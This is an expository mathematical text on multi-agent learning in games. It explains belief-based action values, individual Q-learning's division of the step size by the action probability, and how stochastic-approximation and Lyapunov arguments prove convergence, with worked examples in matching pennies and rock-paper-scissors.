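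Sayin and colleagues give this difference a name in *Supplementary Materials for “Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games”*. A player's action values $q$ are belief-based if the opponent has some mixed strategy $p$ for which

$$q = Rp.$$

The payoff matrix is written $Q$ because in games with several states its entries also include future payoffs. The term "belief-based" was needed to describe an obstacle to proving convergence. Players who see the opponent's moves can always compute their values from a belief, but a payoff-based learner's values may not match any opponent strategy.

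The definition applies to the values, regardless of how the player arrived at them. A payoff learner can therefore have belief-based values by chance, or because its averages have stabilized.

### The convex-hull test

The product $Rp$ is an average of the columns of $R$, one for each of the opponent's moves, weighted by the probabilities in $p$. Action values are belief-based exactly when they lie in the convex hull of these columns, which is the set of all such averages. The hull is a line segment if there are two different columns, and a triangle if there are three that don't lie on one line.

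*Learning to Play against Any Mixture of Opponents* (2020) applies the same fact in practice. A learner first trains separately against each of the opponent's pure strategies, which in effect gives it the columns of the payoff matrix. In a game with one state, it can then find its action values against any mixture by averaging the values it has already learned, without further training.

In matching pennies, the columns of the payoff matrix are $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, so the belief-based values form the segment between those two points. The two values must add up to zero, and each must lie between −1 and 1. Values of 0.6 for heads and −0.6 for tails meet both conditions. If the opponent plays heads with probability $x$, the expected payoff from heads is $2x-1$, which equals 0.6 when $x=0.8$. These values therefore match a belief that the opponent plays heads with probability 0.8.

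Values of 0.5 for heads and 0.1 for tails are not belief-based, because no single strategy of the opponent produces both. Heads is worth 0.5 only if the opponent plays heads with probability 0.75, while tails is worth 0.1 only if that probability is 0.45.

The test is harder to pass when the player has many actions and the opponent has few. If the opponent has two actions, the hull is at most a line segment, however many actions the player has. A player with ten actions then passes only if all ten values are the expected payoffs under the same probability of the opponent's first action.

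### When a constant shift repairs the values

Subtracting 0.3 from action values of 0.5 for heads and 0.1 for tails gives 0.2 and −0.2, which match a belief that the opponent plays heads with probability 0.6. Softmax probabilities don't change when both values shift by the same amount, so a player with a temperature of 0.25 chooses heads about 83 per cent of the time with either pair of values.

In matching pennies, a payoff learner's values can always be shifted this way if they start between −1 and 1. They stay in that range, so they never differ by more than 2, and subtracting their average from each puts them on the segment. In any single round, the player therefore chooses with the same probabilities as some belief learner with the same temperature.

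The overall level of the values still affects what the player expects to earn. With values of 0.5 and 0.1, it expects about 0.43 a round, but with 0.2 and −0.2 it expects about 0.13. This doesn't affect its moves in a game with one state, but it matters when the player uses the expected payoff in one state to judge the moves that lead there.

In rock-paper-scissors a shift may not be enough. Suppose a player values rock at 1 and both paper and scissors at −0.5. Writing $p_R$, $p_P$ and $p_S$ for the probabilities of the opponent's moves, a matching belief would have to satisfy

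$$p_S-p_P=1,\qquad p_R-p_S=-0.5,\qquad p_P-p_R=-0.5,$$

with the probabilities adding up to one. The only solution is $p_R=1/3$, $p_P=-1/6$ and $p_S=5/6$, and a probability cannot be negative. Adding a constant to every value doesn't help. Belief-based values in this game must add up to zero, which these already do, so any shift would break that condition.

Under any belief, the value of rock minus the value of scissors is $(p_S-p_P)-(p_P-p_R)=1-3p_P$, which is at most 1. The same limit applies to paper over rock and to scissors over paper. The player in the example values rock at 1.5 above scissors, and a shift leaves that gap unchanged, so no belief can match these values even after a shift.

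An observer who knew the temperature could detect this mismatch. At a temperature of 0.25, the player chooses rock 99.5 per cent of the time and splits the rest evenly between paper and scissors. A belief learner that values paper and scissors equally can value rock at most 1 above them, so at the same temperature it would choose rock no more than about 96.5 per cent of the time. An observer who did not know the temperature could explain the play equally well as that of a belief learner with a lower temperature.

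Games with two actions can fail in this way too. In Nash's coordination example, the second action always gives a payoff of 0 and the first never gives less. If a payoff learner initially values the second action more, no belief could justify that preference, with or without a shift.

### How payoff averages come to match no belief

The rock-paper-scissors values above could come from an ordinary payoff learner after only five rounds:

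| Player's action | Opponent's action | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | Scissors | 1 |
| **Paper** | Scissors | −1 |
| **Paper** | Paper | 0 |
| **Scissors** | Rock | −1 |
| **Scissors** | Scissors | 0 |

The player averages its payoffs correctly and gets 1 for rock, −0.5 for paper and −0.5 for scissors. A belief learner that started with an empty tally and saw the same five rounds would believe that the opponent plays rock 20 per cent of the time, paper 20 per cent and scissors 60 per cent. It would value rock at 0.4, paper at −0.4 and scissors at 0.

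The two learners disagree because each of the payoff learner's averages comes from different rounds. The player used rock only against scissors, while it used paper against scissors once and against paper once. If $p_a$ denotes the frequencies of the opponent's moves in the rounds when the player chose $a$, then the average payoff from $a$ is

$$q(a)=\sum_b R(a,b)\,p_a(b).$$

A belief learner uses the same $p$ in every row, while a payoff learner has a separate $p_a$ for each action. The payoff learner's values are belief-based if all the $p_a$ are equal, and otherwise can be belief-based only by coincidence.

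Sometimes the $p_a$ differ because the opponent's moves were correlated with the player's own. In the Fudenberg and Kreps example, the two players' moves always coincide, and averaged payoffs give both actions a value of 0. Under any belief, the two values in that game add up to 1, so values of 0 and 0 are not belief-based. They still accurately reflect the correlation in past play, which no single belief can capture.

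Values that fail the test can still be close to belief-based. The mismatch between values $q$ and a belief $p$ is the length of the vector $q-Rp$, which is zero when the values match the belief. For values of 0.5 and 0.1 in matching pennies, the closest belief-based values are 0.2 and −0.2, with a mismatch of about 0.42. For the rock-paper-scissors player, the closest belief is that the opponent plays rock a quarter of the time and scissors the rest, with a mismatch of about 0.35.

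If the opponent draws its next move independently from some strategy, the player's error is at least as large as the smallest possible mismatch, because the correct values for that round lie in the convex hull of the payoff vectors. Values of 0.5 and 0.1 are therefore at least 0.42 away from the correct ones, whatever the opponent's strategy.

### Several beliefs can match the same values

Suppose the opponent in matching pennies can show heads with either a gold coin or a silver coin. The payoffs depend only on heads or tails, so the two ways of showing heads have identical columns in the payoff matrix. Values of 0.6 and −0.6 still match a total probability of 0.8 for heads, but this total can be split between the coins in any way. A belief that the opponent shows only gold heads gives the same values as a belief that it shows only silver heads.

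Several beliefs can also match the same action values when one column is a weighted average of others. Suppose the opponent has a single coin but may refuse to show it, in which case both players get 0. This adds the column $(0,0)$, which is halfway between the other two. Values of 0 and 0 then match the belief that the opponent will certainly refuse, the belief that it will show heads or tails with equal probability, and every mixture of the two.

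Two beliefs $p$ and $p'$ give the same values exactly when $R(p-p')=0$. If the opponent has at least two more actions than the player, some values always match more than one belief, because the player has too few values to determine all the probabilities.

This ambiguity does not affect the player's choice, since all the matching beliefs give the same values and hence the same smoothed best response. But it limits what anyone can learn about the opponent from the player's values. It could also matter if the payoffs changed. If silver heads started to pay differently from gold heads, beliefs that used to give the same values would give different ones.

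### The belief a player holds and the belief its values imply

An implied belief is any mixed strategy of the opponent that reproduces the player's action values, even if the player has never considered it. A belief learner's actual belief is always one of its implied beliefs. A payoff learner has no belief about the opponent, but its values may still imply one.

A payoff learner usually could not work out its implied belief, because getting from $q$ back to $p$ requires the payoff matrix, which it doesn't know. When Sayin and colleagues write that players infer the opponent's strategy through their action values, they mean that the values contain information about the strategy, and no step of the learning rule calculates $p$. Ozdaglar and colleagues also use "belief" for a payoff learner's estimate of its own action values, which is a belief about payoffs, not a forecast of the opponent's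 moves.

Neither kind of belief has to match what the opponent is doing now. Suppose an opponent in matching pennies plays heads 80 per cent of the time for many rounds and then switches to 30 per cent. By the time of the switch, a belief learner and a payoff learner, both with a step size of 0.1 and a temperature of 0.25, have reached values of about 0.6 for heads and −0.6 for tails. The belief learner holds a belief of 0.8 that the opponent will play heads, and the payoff learner's values imply the same belief. Just after the switch, heads is actually worth −0.4 and tails 0.4, so both learners prefer the wrong action.

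After about nine more rounds, the belief learner's forecast has fallen to 0.5 on average, and it values both actions at about 0. The payoff learner's value for heads has also fallen to about 0, because it has been playing heads almost every round. It has probably not tried tails since the switch, so its value for tails is still about −0.6. Its two values therefore no longer match any belief about the opponent.

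The belief learner's values were belief-based throughout, yet they were wrong in every one of those rounds. Values that match a belief are consistent with one another because they are all correct against the same imagined opponent, but the real opponent may be playing quite differently.

Sayin and colleagues prove that a payoff learner's values eventually match a belief about the opponent, but this belief has the same limitation. The analyst starts with an arbitrary distribution and moves it a step towards the opponent's mixed strategy each round. The resulting belief is a weighted average of the opponent's past strategies, so it can lag well behind an opponent whose strategy keeps changing.

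### Calibration and universal consistency

Two other properties studied in learning in games sound similar to being belief-based. Both measure a player against a long record of actual play, whereas testing whether action values are belief-based requires only the current values and the payoff matrix.

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, describe forecasts as calibrated when they are close to average realised frequencies. For example, a calibrated weather forecaster sees rain on about 30 per cent of the days given a 30 per cent chance of rain. Foster and Vohra (1997), in *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium*, apply the idea to a player's forecasts of its opponent. They group the rounds by forecast and, in each group, measure the gap between the forecast and how often the opponent actually played each action. The forecasts are calibrated if the average gap,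 weighted by the number of rounds in each group, goes to zero.

Calibration is demanding because the rounds are grouped. Without grouping, a forecaster could easily match the average forecast to the overall frequency by predicting that each day will repeat the day before, as Perchet (2013) points out in *Approachability, Regret and Calibration*.

A belief learner can easily fail to be calibrated. Suppose player 1 in matching pennies uses fictitious play with equal starting weights, and the opponent alternates between heads and tails, starting with heads. After every even number of rounds, player 1's weights on heads and tails are equal, so it forecasts a 50 per cent chance of heads. It makes this forecast in half of all rounds, and the opponent plays heads in every one of them.

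Fictitious play's forecasts are deterministic, and according to results that Perchet cites, no deterministic forecasting rule can be calibrated against every sequence. Foster and Vohra give a randomised rule that can.

A learning rule is universally consistent if, whatever the opponent does, the player earns at least as much in the long run as the best single action would have earned against the opponent's overall frequencies. Exact fictitious play lacks this guarantee. Fudenberg and Levine (1995), in *Conditional Universal Consistency*, explain that every rule with this guarantee must randomise at least sometimes, because an opponent who could predict each action could always choose the reply that is worst for the player. Li and Tewari (2016), in *Sampled Fictitious Play is Hannan Consistent*, note that "no regret" and "Hannan consistent" are other names for the same property.

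The alternating opponent shows why fictitious play is not universally consistent. Suppose player 1 plays tails whenever its tally of the opponent's past actions is level. The opponent plays heads, and player 1 loses. Heads is now ahead in the tally, so player 1 plays heads, the opponent plays tails, and player 1 loses again. Player 1 loses every round, although always playing heads would have earned an average of 0. *Consistency and Cautious Fictitious Play* shows that fictitious play does nearly as well as the best single action if it switches actions infrequently, but here player 1 switches every round.

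Smoothed fictitious play avoids these losses. As its values approach zero, it comes close to tossing a fair coin and earns about 0 on average. Faure and Benaïm (2011), in *Consistency of vanishingly smooth fictitious play*, describe it as "almost" consistent. Li and Tewari show that a player can also get the necessary randomness by playing a best response to a random sample of the opponent's past moves.

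Universal consistency is a modest standard. Fudenberg and Levine show this with an opponent who alternates between heads and tails. A player can meet the standard without noticing the pattern, even though a player who noticed it could win every round. Their stronger version sorts the rounds into categories, such as those that follow heads and those that follow tails, and requires the player to do well within each one. The player can meet this standard by keeping a separate tally for each category and combining smoothed fictitious plays based on those tallies.

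Calibrated forecasts don't guarantee good payoffs either. In an example from Foster and Vohra, both players of matching pennies forecast 50 per cent heads every round. Both actions then look equally good, and both players break the tie by playing tails in odd rounds and heads in even rounds. Each player's forecasts are calibrated, because the other player does play heads half the time. But the coins match every round, so player 2 always loses. (Foster and Vohra prove that players with calibrated forecasts reach the set of correlated equilibria, in which no player gains by departing from a mediator's private recommendations, if they play best responses and always break the same tie in the same way. The example shows why they need the condition on ties.)

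The table compares four players whose opponents alternate between heads and tails. Each could have earned an average of 0 by always playing heads.

| Player | Belief-based values | Calibrated forecasts | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fictitious play, ties broken towards tails** | yes | no | −1 |
| **Smoothed fictitious play** | yes | no | about 0 |
| **Smoothed fictitious play with 5 added to every value** | no | no | about 0 |
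| **Player 2 in Foster and Vohra's example** | yes | yes | −1 |

If a player using smoothed fictitious play in matching pennies adds 5 to every action value, their choice probabilities don't change, so they keep whatever payoff guarantee smoothed fictitious play has. But the values are no longer belief-based, because no belief about the opponent can make an action worth more than 1 in this game.

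## How payoff-based values come to match a belief

Payoff averages fail to match a belief when each action's average comes from a different sample of the opponent's play. Individual Q-learning (Leslie and Collins, 2005) corrects this by changing only the step size in the plain payoff rule. If the steps also shrink at a suitable rate, then in every two-player game the player's values approach those that some belief would give.

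### The individual Q-learning rule

A player using the rule goes through four steps each round:

1. It turns its action values $q$ into a mixed strategy $\pi$, using softmax or another smoothed best response.
2. It draws an action $a$ from $\pi$.
3. It receives a payoff $r$.
4. It moves the value of $a$ towards $r$, with a step equal to $\alpha$ divided by the probability of $a$, and leaves its other values alone.

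As a formula, the last step is

$$q(a) \leftarrow q(a) + \frac{\alpha}{\pi(a)}\,\bigl(r - q(a)\bigr).$$

The player has already computed $\pi(a)$, so it needs no more information than a plain payoff learner. It also never divides by zero, because a smoothed best response gives every action positive probability. *Generalized Individual Q-learning for Polymatrix Games with Partial Observations* (2024), which extends the rule to larger games, calls this an inherent exploration property.

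Leslie's doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement learning in games* (2004), studies the same rule. It credits the division to Fudenberg and Levine's 1998 book *The Theory of Learning in Games* and gives two reasons for it. First, a player rarely takes a low-probability action, so it should learn a lot from the payoff when it does. Second, in two-player games, the division makes the values move much as they would for smoothed belief learners, whose behaviour game theorists already understood fairly well.

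Dividing by a very small probability can make the step larger than 1, which would move the value past the payoff. Leslie saw no problems from this in practice and assumed that the values stay bounded. Sayin and colleagues cap the step at 1 and show that the cap no longer matters once $\alpha$ is small enough.

### Every value moves at the same expected rate

In the earlier round of matching pennies, player 1 values both actions at 0, chooses by tossing a fair coin and has $\alpha = 0.1$, and the opponent plays heads. Dividing the step by one half, the probability of the chosen action, doubles it to 0.2. If player 1 shows heads, it wins 1 and its values become 0.2 for heads and 0 for tails. If it shows tails, it loses 1 and its values become 0 for heads and −0.2 for tails. The two cases are equally likely, so the average change is 0.1 for heads and −0.1 for tails, which equals the belief learner's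 change. Under the plain payoff rule, the average change was half as large.

The new values aren't belief-based in either case, since they don't add up to zero. The rule reproduces the belief learner's update only on average.

The agreement does not depend on the fair coin. Suppose player 1 values heads at 0.2 and tails at −0.2, which matches a belief that the opponent plays heads with probability 0.6. Player 1 chooses with a temperature of 0.25, and the opponent again plays heads.

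| | Probability | Step | New value of heads | New value of tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 shows heads** | 0.83 | 0.12 | 0.296 | −0.200 |
| **Player 1 shows tails** | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.200 | −0.676 |
| **Average of the two cases** | | | 0.280 | −0.280 |
| **Belief learner** | | 0.10 | 0.280 | −0.280 |

Player 1 shows tails about a fifth as often as heads, but learns about five times as much from each payoff when it does.

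For the general calculation, let the opponent draw its move from a mixed strategy $\sigma$. The player chooses $a$ with probability $\pi(a)$, and the payoff it then receives is on average $(R\sigma)(a)$, the expected payoff of $a$ against $\sigma$. The expected change in $q(a)$ is therefore

$$\pi(a)\cdot\frac{\alpha}{\pi(a)}\cdot\bigl((R\sigma)(a) - q(a)\bigr) = \alpha\,\bigl((R\sigma)(a) - q(a)\bigr).$$

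The probability cancels, so every value moves towards its current expected payoff at the same rate $\alpha$. As Sayin and colleagues put it, the division makes the updates synchronous in expectation. The calculation assumes that the opponent's draw in a round does not depend on the player's draw in that round, though both can depend on anything that happened earlier.

Statisticians use the same device, called inverse probability weighting, to correct for uneven sampling. *Penalty-regulated dynamics and robust learning procedures in games* (2013) uses it to reduce the work in a procedure that updates a score for each of a player's actions. Dividing by the probability of the chosen action gives an unbiased estimate of the full update from a single payoff, so the player can skip the other actions. *Convergence of Heterogeneous Learning Dynamics in Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (2023) puts belief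 learners and individual Q-learners at the two ends of a family of rules that differ in how often the player sees the opponent's move.

### From noisy rounds to a limiting equation

An agreement on average is useful only if the deviations from the average cancel over time. To separate the two, write the update in round $k$ as

$$q_{k+1} = q_k + \alpha_k\,\bigl(R\sigma_k - q_k + \omega_k\bigr).$$

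The term $R\sigma_k - q_k$ is the average movement, or drift, and the noise $\omega_k$ is the difference between the actual update and the drift. In the fair-coin round, the drift is $(1,-1)$, and the noise is $(1,1)$ if player 1 shows heads and $(-1,-1)$ if player 1 shows tails. In every round, the noise averages to zero given everything that happened before that round.

The mathematics of such updates is called stochastic approximation. According to Leslie, Robbins and Monro introduced it in 1951 to find where a function equals zero when every measurement of the function contains an error. Their method takes a small step after each measurement so that the errors cancel. In the 1970s, Ljung and then Kushner and Clark developed a more general approach that compares the noisy path with the solution of a differential equation.

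Let round $k$ last for $\alpha_k$ units of time. With a constant step of 0.01, one unit of time is 100 rounds. The values and strategies hardly change from one round to the next, so the 100 drifts point in nearly the same direction and add up. The noise terms change sign at random, so they partly cancel. If each has size 1, then 100 of them, each multiplied by 0.01, typically sum to about 0.1. With a step of 0.0001, one unit of time is 10,000 rounds, and the noise typically sums to about 0.01, while the drift adds up to as much as before. As the steps shrink, the path gets closer to one that follows the drift alone.

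When both players use the rule, the opponent's strategy is the smoothed best response to its own action values. Writing $\text{br}_1(q_1)$ and $\text{br}_2(q_2)$ for the two smoothed best responses, the limiting equations are

$$\frac{dq_1}{dt} = R_1\,\text{br}_2(q_2) - q_1, \qquad \frac{dq_2}{dt} = R_2\,\text{br}_1(q_1) - q_2.$$

Each player's action values move towards the expected payoffs against the opponent's current strategy. How often a player uses an action no longer affects how fast the player learns that action's value, though the player's choices still influence the opponent.

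Smoothed belief learners have a similar pair of equations, in which $p_2$ is player 1's belief about player 2 and $p_1$ is player 2's belief about player 1:

$$\frac{dp_2}{dt} = \text{br}_2(R_2p_1) - p_2, \qquad \frac{dp_1}{dt} = \text{br}_1(R_1p_2) - p_1.$$

If the payoff learners' values start out equal to $R_1p_2$ and $R_2p_1$, they stay equal to them, and the two systems follow the same path. Fudenberg and Levine had noticed that belief learners' values move in this way. Leslie reversed the observation, so that results about belief learners could apply to payoff learners, and called starting values of this kind "belief-based". (Leslie is also one of the authors of the 2021 paper by Sayin and colleagues that uses the term.)

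A payoff learner's values may start anywhere. Even if they start at zero, as in matching pennies, the first payoff can leave them matching no belief. A proof therefore has to show that the values approach the belief-based ones from any starting point.

### Why the mismatch vanishes

Sayin and colleagues do this by adding a belief to the equations. Consider player 1's values, now written simply as $q$, with payoff matrix $R$, and write br for the opponent's smoothed best response at each moment. Choose any mixed strategy of the opponent as a starting belief $p$, and let it change according to

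$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \text{br} - p.$$

The belief exists only in the proof. It depends on how the players play, but neither player uses it, so adding it doesn't change their play. It remains a probability distribution because it always moves straight towards another one.

The mismatch between the values and this belief is $e = q - Rp$. Its rate of change is

$$\frac{de}{dt} = \frac{dq}{dt} - R\,\frac{dp}{dt} = (R\,\text{br} - q) - R\,(\text{br} - p) = -(q - Rp) = -e.$$

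The terms containing the opponent's strategy cancel, so the mismatch is $e(t) = e(0)\exp(-t)$, and each unit of time removes about 63 per cent of the remaining mismatch. Sayin and colleagues express this using $H$, the sum of the squared lengths of the two players' mismatches, which obeys $dH/dt = -2H$.

The values $q$ and the belief's expected payoffs $Rp$ both move towards $R\,\text{br}$, each closing the same fraction of its distance to that point at every instant. The gap between $q$ and $Rp$ therefore shrinks, however $R\,\text{br}$ moves.

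The earlier matching pennies values of 0.5 for heads and 0.1 for tails had a mismatch of about 0.42 with the nearest belief, which was that the opponent plays heads with probability 0.6. If the belief in the proof starts at 0.6, the mismatch falls to 0.16 after one unit of time, 0.02 after three and 0.003 after five. The opponent's play does not affect these figures.

The proof uses no property of the payoff matrix, so the game can be zero-sum, identical-interest or neither. It also does not require the opponent to play a smoothed best response, because any sequence of mixed strategies would cancel in the same way, even if the opponent uses a different learning rule or does not learn.

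Play also doesn't have to converge for the players' values to match a belief. In Shapley's game, each player has three actions arranged in a circle, and scores a point if the opponent plays the action that comes next after its own. Leslie reports a run of individual Q-learning in this game that fails to converge. The players' values still come to match a belief, though the belief keeps changing as play changes. Proving convergence to an equilibrium takes a further argument, which does depend on the class of game.

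Leslie's proof that the values become belief-based is more geometric. In matching pennies, belief-based values lie on a segment of the line where the two values add up to zero. The learner's values move towards a target point on that segment, so their sum shrinks at the rate $e^{-t}$ and they approach the line. A smoothed best response never puts all its probability on one action, so the target stays away from the segment's ends, and values on the line enter the segment in finite time. In a general game, the convex hull of the payoff columns replaces the segment.

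For the full result, Leslie needed to assume that every path starting from belief-based values leads to the same point. This assumption holds in zero-sum games, and a remark in the thesis sketches how to relax it for identical-interest games. Tracking a belief alongside the values makes the assumption unnecessary and also gives the rate.

### The proof in discrete rounds

The players meet in rounds, of course, and a differential equation only approximates what they do. For the mismatch, however, there is no need to approximate. Let the belief take the same steps as the values:

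$$p_{k+1} = p_k + \alpha_k\,(\sigma_k - p_k).$$

Multiplying this by $R$ and subtracting it from the update for $q$ gives

$$e_{k+1} = (1-\alpha_k)\,e_k + \alpha_k\,\omega_k.$$

This is exact in every round when the cap on the step does not apply. Each round removes a fraction $\alpha_k$ of the old mismatch and adds a little noise, so the step sizes have to shrink the mismatch while limiting the noise.

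To remove the old mismatch, the steps must add up to infinity. With steps of $1/k$ they do. A mismatch present at the end of round 1 keeps half its size after round 2, a third after round 3 and one hundredth after round 100, leaving aside any new noise. Steps of $1/k^2$ shrink too quickly. The product

$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{4}\right)\left(1-\tfrac{1}{9}\right)\left(1-\tfrac{1}{16}\right)\cdots$$

approaches one half, so half of the mismatch present after round 1 would remain forever.

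To control the noise, the steps must also shrink to zero. Let $v_k$ be the average squared length of the mismatch over all the ways play could have gone, and suppose that the average squared length of the noise is never more than some number $C$. When the right-hand side of the update is squared, the product of old mismatch and new noise averages to zero, because the noise averages to zero whatever happened before. That leaves

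$$v_{k+1} \le (1-\alpha_k)^2\,v_k + \alpha_k^2\,C \le (1-\alpha_k)\,v_k + \alpha_k\,(\alpha_k C).$$

The last expression is a weighted average of $v_k$ and $\alpha_k C$. As the steps go to zero, so does $\alpha_k C$, and $v_k$ goes to zero with it if the steps add up to infinity. With a constant step, $\alpha_k C$ would not shrink, so some mismatch would remain permanently.

This argument shows that the mismatch becomes small on average, but an unlucky run of play might still have occasional large mismatches. To rule that out with probability one, it is enough that the squares of the steps have a finite sum. The accumulated noise $\sum_k \alpha_k\omega_k$ then settles at a finite limit, so the noise that arrives late in the run cannot add up to much. The standard conditions are therefore

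$$\sum_k \alpha_k = \infty \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_k \alpha_k^2 < \infty.$$

Steps of $1/k^{\rho}$ satisfy both conditions when $\rho$ is greater than 0.5 and at most 1. Sayin and colleagues use $\rho = 0.9$ in their simulations.

The bound $C$ depends on the temperature because the noise contains a division by $\pi(a)$. With bounded values and a fixed positive temperature, every action's probability stays above some positive floor, and $C$ is finite. If the temperature falls towards zero, the floor disappears. Sayin and colleagues then also require the squares of the divided steps, $(\alpha_k/\pi_k(a))^2$, to have a finite sum. Their conditions allow the temperature to fall to zero, but no faster than a constant divided by $\log k$, because the player has to keep trying its worse actions often enough for the noise to cancel.

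### The belief that the values match

The belief is a weighted average of the opponent's mixed strategies so far. The weights are equal with steps of $1/k$, while larger steps give recent strategies more weight. In the limiting equation, a strategy from one unit of time ago has 37 per cent of the current strategy's weight, and one from three units ago has 5 per cent. If the opponent also uses individual Q-learning, these strategies are its past smoothed best responses.

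The starting belief was arbitrary, but it matters less over time. If two analysts start with different beliefs and apply the same update, the difference between their beliefs shrinks at the rate $e^{-t}$, just as the mismatch does.

A belief learner's forecast has a similar form, except that it averages the opponent's actual moves instead of the mixed strategies behind them. Suppose an observer watches the same game and keeps a forecast $\hat p$ of this kind, using the payoff learner's step sizes:

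$$\hat p_{k+1} = \hat p_k + \alpha_k\,(e_{b_k} - \hat p_k),$$

where $e_{b_k}$ again puts probability one on the opponent's move. The difference between $\hat p$ and $p$ then obeys an equation of the same form as the mismatch,

$$\hat p_{k+1} - p_{k+1} = (1-\alpha_k)(\hat p_k - p_k) + \alpha_k\,(e_{b_k} - \sigma_k).$$

The last term is noise that averages to zero, because the opponent draws its move from $\sigma_k$. The difference therefore converges to zero under the same step-size conditions. Since $q$ approaches $Rp$ and $\hat p$ approaches $p$, $q$ also approaches $R\hat p$.

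A payoff learner who sees none of the opponent's moves thus ends up with the same action values as a belief learner who has watched all of them, provided both face the same sequence of play. If they played the opponent separately, the two games could diverge by chance, and each learner's values would match the history of its own game. If the opponent has recently changed its strategy, both learners' values will be out of date by about the same amount.

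The belief is updated with the step sizes of the player whose values are being matched, so the two players can use different step sizes. According to *Convergence of Heterogeneous Learning Dynamics in Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, the earlier convergence guarantees for smoothed fictitious play and individual Q-learning require all players to use the same rule with identical step sizes. The mismatch between the values and the belief vanishes without either condition.

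### What goes wrong without the division

Under the plain payoff rule with the same $\alpha$ for every action, the expected change in $q(a)$ keeps its factor of $\pi(a)$, and the limiting equation becomes

$$\frac{dq(a)}{dt} = \pi(a)\,\bigl((R\sigma)(a) - q(a)\bigr).$$

Values of frequently used actions now move faster than values of rarely used ones. If the player always tosses a fair coin, both values move at half speed, and so does the belief they match. If the probabilities are unequal, the values move at different speeds and can stop matching a belief.

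To isolate the effect, hold player 1 of matching pennies to a fixed mix of 90 per cent heads and 10 per cent tails. The opponent has played heads for so long that player 1 values heads at 1 and tails at −1. Both values match a belief of 1 in heads. The opponent then switches to tails for good. Using the limiting equation, the values $t$ units of time later are

$$q(\text{heads}) = -1 + 2e^{-0.9t}, \qquad q(\text{tails}) = 1 - 2e^{-0.1t}.$$

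In matching pennies, each action's value on its own corresponds to one belief $x$ that the opponent will play heads. Solving $q(\text{heads}) = 2x-1$ gives $x = e^{-0.9t}$, and solving $q(\text{tails}) = 1-2x$ gives $x = e^{-0.1t}$. At $t = 1$, the value of heads implies a belief of 0.41, while the value of tails implies 0.90.

| Time since the switch | Belief in heads implied by the value of heads | Belief in heads implied by the value of tails | Belief implied by both values with the division |
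|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **1** | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| **2** | 0.17 | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| **5** | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| **10** | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.00 |

With a step of 0.01, one unit of time is 100 rounds, in which player 1 updates its value for heads about 90 times and its value for tails about 10 times. The values become −0.19 for heads and −0.81 for tails, so player 1 expects to lose with either action. With the division, they would be −0.26 and 0.26, correctly showing that tails had become the better choice.

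The gap between the two implied beliefs peaks at 0.68 after about 2.7 units of time. It then closes slowly, because the opponent never switches back and even the value of the rarely used action eventually catches up. So the plain rule can also eventually produce values that match a belief, provided that the opponent stops changing its behavior and the player keeps trying every action.

Instead of dividing by a probability, a player can correct the imbalance in this example by making its step for each action one over the number of times it has used that action. Its values are then ordinary payoff averages. Since it uses tails a ninth as often as heads, its steps for tails are about nine times as large, and both values move at the same expected rate. The two corrections agree only while the player's mix stays the same, because the count depends on all its past play while the division uses the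 probability in the current round.

The Fudenberg and Kreps game, in which two players earn 1 for choosing different actions and 0 for choosing the same one, shows what happens when the mix changes. Suppose both players choose A with probability 0.9 in odd rounds and 0.1 in even rounds, drawing their actions independently each time. Choosing A then earns 0.1 on average in odd rounds and 0.9 in even rounds. Nine tenths of a player's payoffs from A come from odd rounds, so its average payoff from A approaches

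$$0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18.$$

By symmetry, its average payoff from B also approaches 0.18. Under any belief, the two values in this game add up to 1, so no belief matches these averages, and further play in the same pattern won't change that. The division corrects the averages by giving each payoff from A nine times as much weight in an even round as in an odd one, so that odd and even rounds count equally. The values of A and B then both approach 0.5, which matches a belief that the opponent chooses A half the time.

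Changing strategies slowly is another way, besides the division, to keep the implied beliefs close to one another, since they differ because the opponent's strategy changes while the player is still collecting payoffs. Leslie studies a method in which each player updates its values by the plain rule and separately moves its strategy towards the smoothed best response at a slower rate. By the time either strategy has changed much, the players have fresh payoffs for all their actions. *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Payoff-Based Independent Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (2023) presents a later algorithm that also moves strategies gradually, and names individual Q-learning as the most closely related earlier work. These methods avoid the very large steps that come from dividing by small probabilities, but each player has to store a strategy as well as its action values and no longer plays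 the smoothed best response to its current values.

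## What the match contributes to convergence proofs

Values can match a belief that keeps moving, so a convergence proof needs more than the match. For individual Q-learning, the full argument has four premises:

1. In every two-player game, each player's action values come to match a belief about the opponent.
2. The two beliefs then move as they would in smoothed fictitious play, apart from an error that goes to zero.
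3. In certain games, smoothed fictitious play has a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls along every path until play reaches a Nash distribution.
4. A Lyapunov function still controls the process when the updates contain noise and error, as long as both die away.

If all four premises hold, payoff learners converge to a Nash distribution in those games. The premise about matching holds because the mismatch decays, and the premise about the error holds because softmax is smooth. If player 2's values differ from the expected payoffs under its implied belief by a mismatch of length $m$, its strategy differs from the belief learner's by at most $m/(2\tau)$. At a temperature of 0.1, a mismatch of 0.01 changes the strategy by at most 0.05.

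### The zero-sum case

It is easiest to begin with two smoothed belief learners, whose values match their beliefs exactly. As before, $p_2$ is player 1's belief about player 2, and $p_1$ is player 2's belief about player 1. The values are $q_1 = R_1p_2$ and $q_2 = R_2p_1$. Writing $b_1$ and $b_2$ for the smoothed best responses to these values, the beliefs follow

$$\frac{dp_1}{dt} = b_1 - p_1, \qquad \frac{dp_2}{dt} = b_2 - p_2.$$

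Let $W(q)$ be the best smoothed payoff available to a player with values $q$, that is, the maximum of $\pi\cdot q + \tau H(\pi)$ over all mixed strategies $\pi$, where $\pi\cdot q$ is short for $\sum_a \pi(a)q(a)$. The Lyapunov function is

$$V = W(q_1) + W(q_2) - \tau H(p_1) - \tau H(p_2).$$

$V$ is never negative. One of the strategies player 1 could choose is $p_1$, so $W(q_1) \ge p_1\cdot q_1 + \tau H(p_1)$, and the same holds for player 2. Adding the two inequalities gives

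$$V \ge p_1\cdot R_1p_2 + p_2\cdot R_2p_1 = 0.$$

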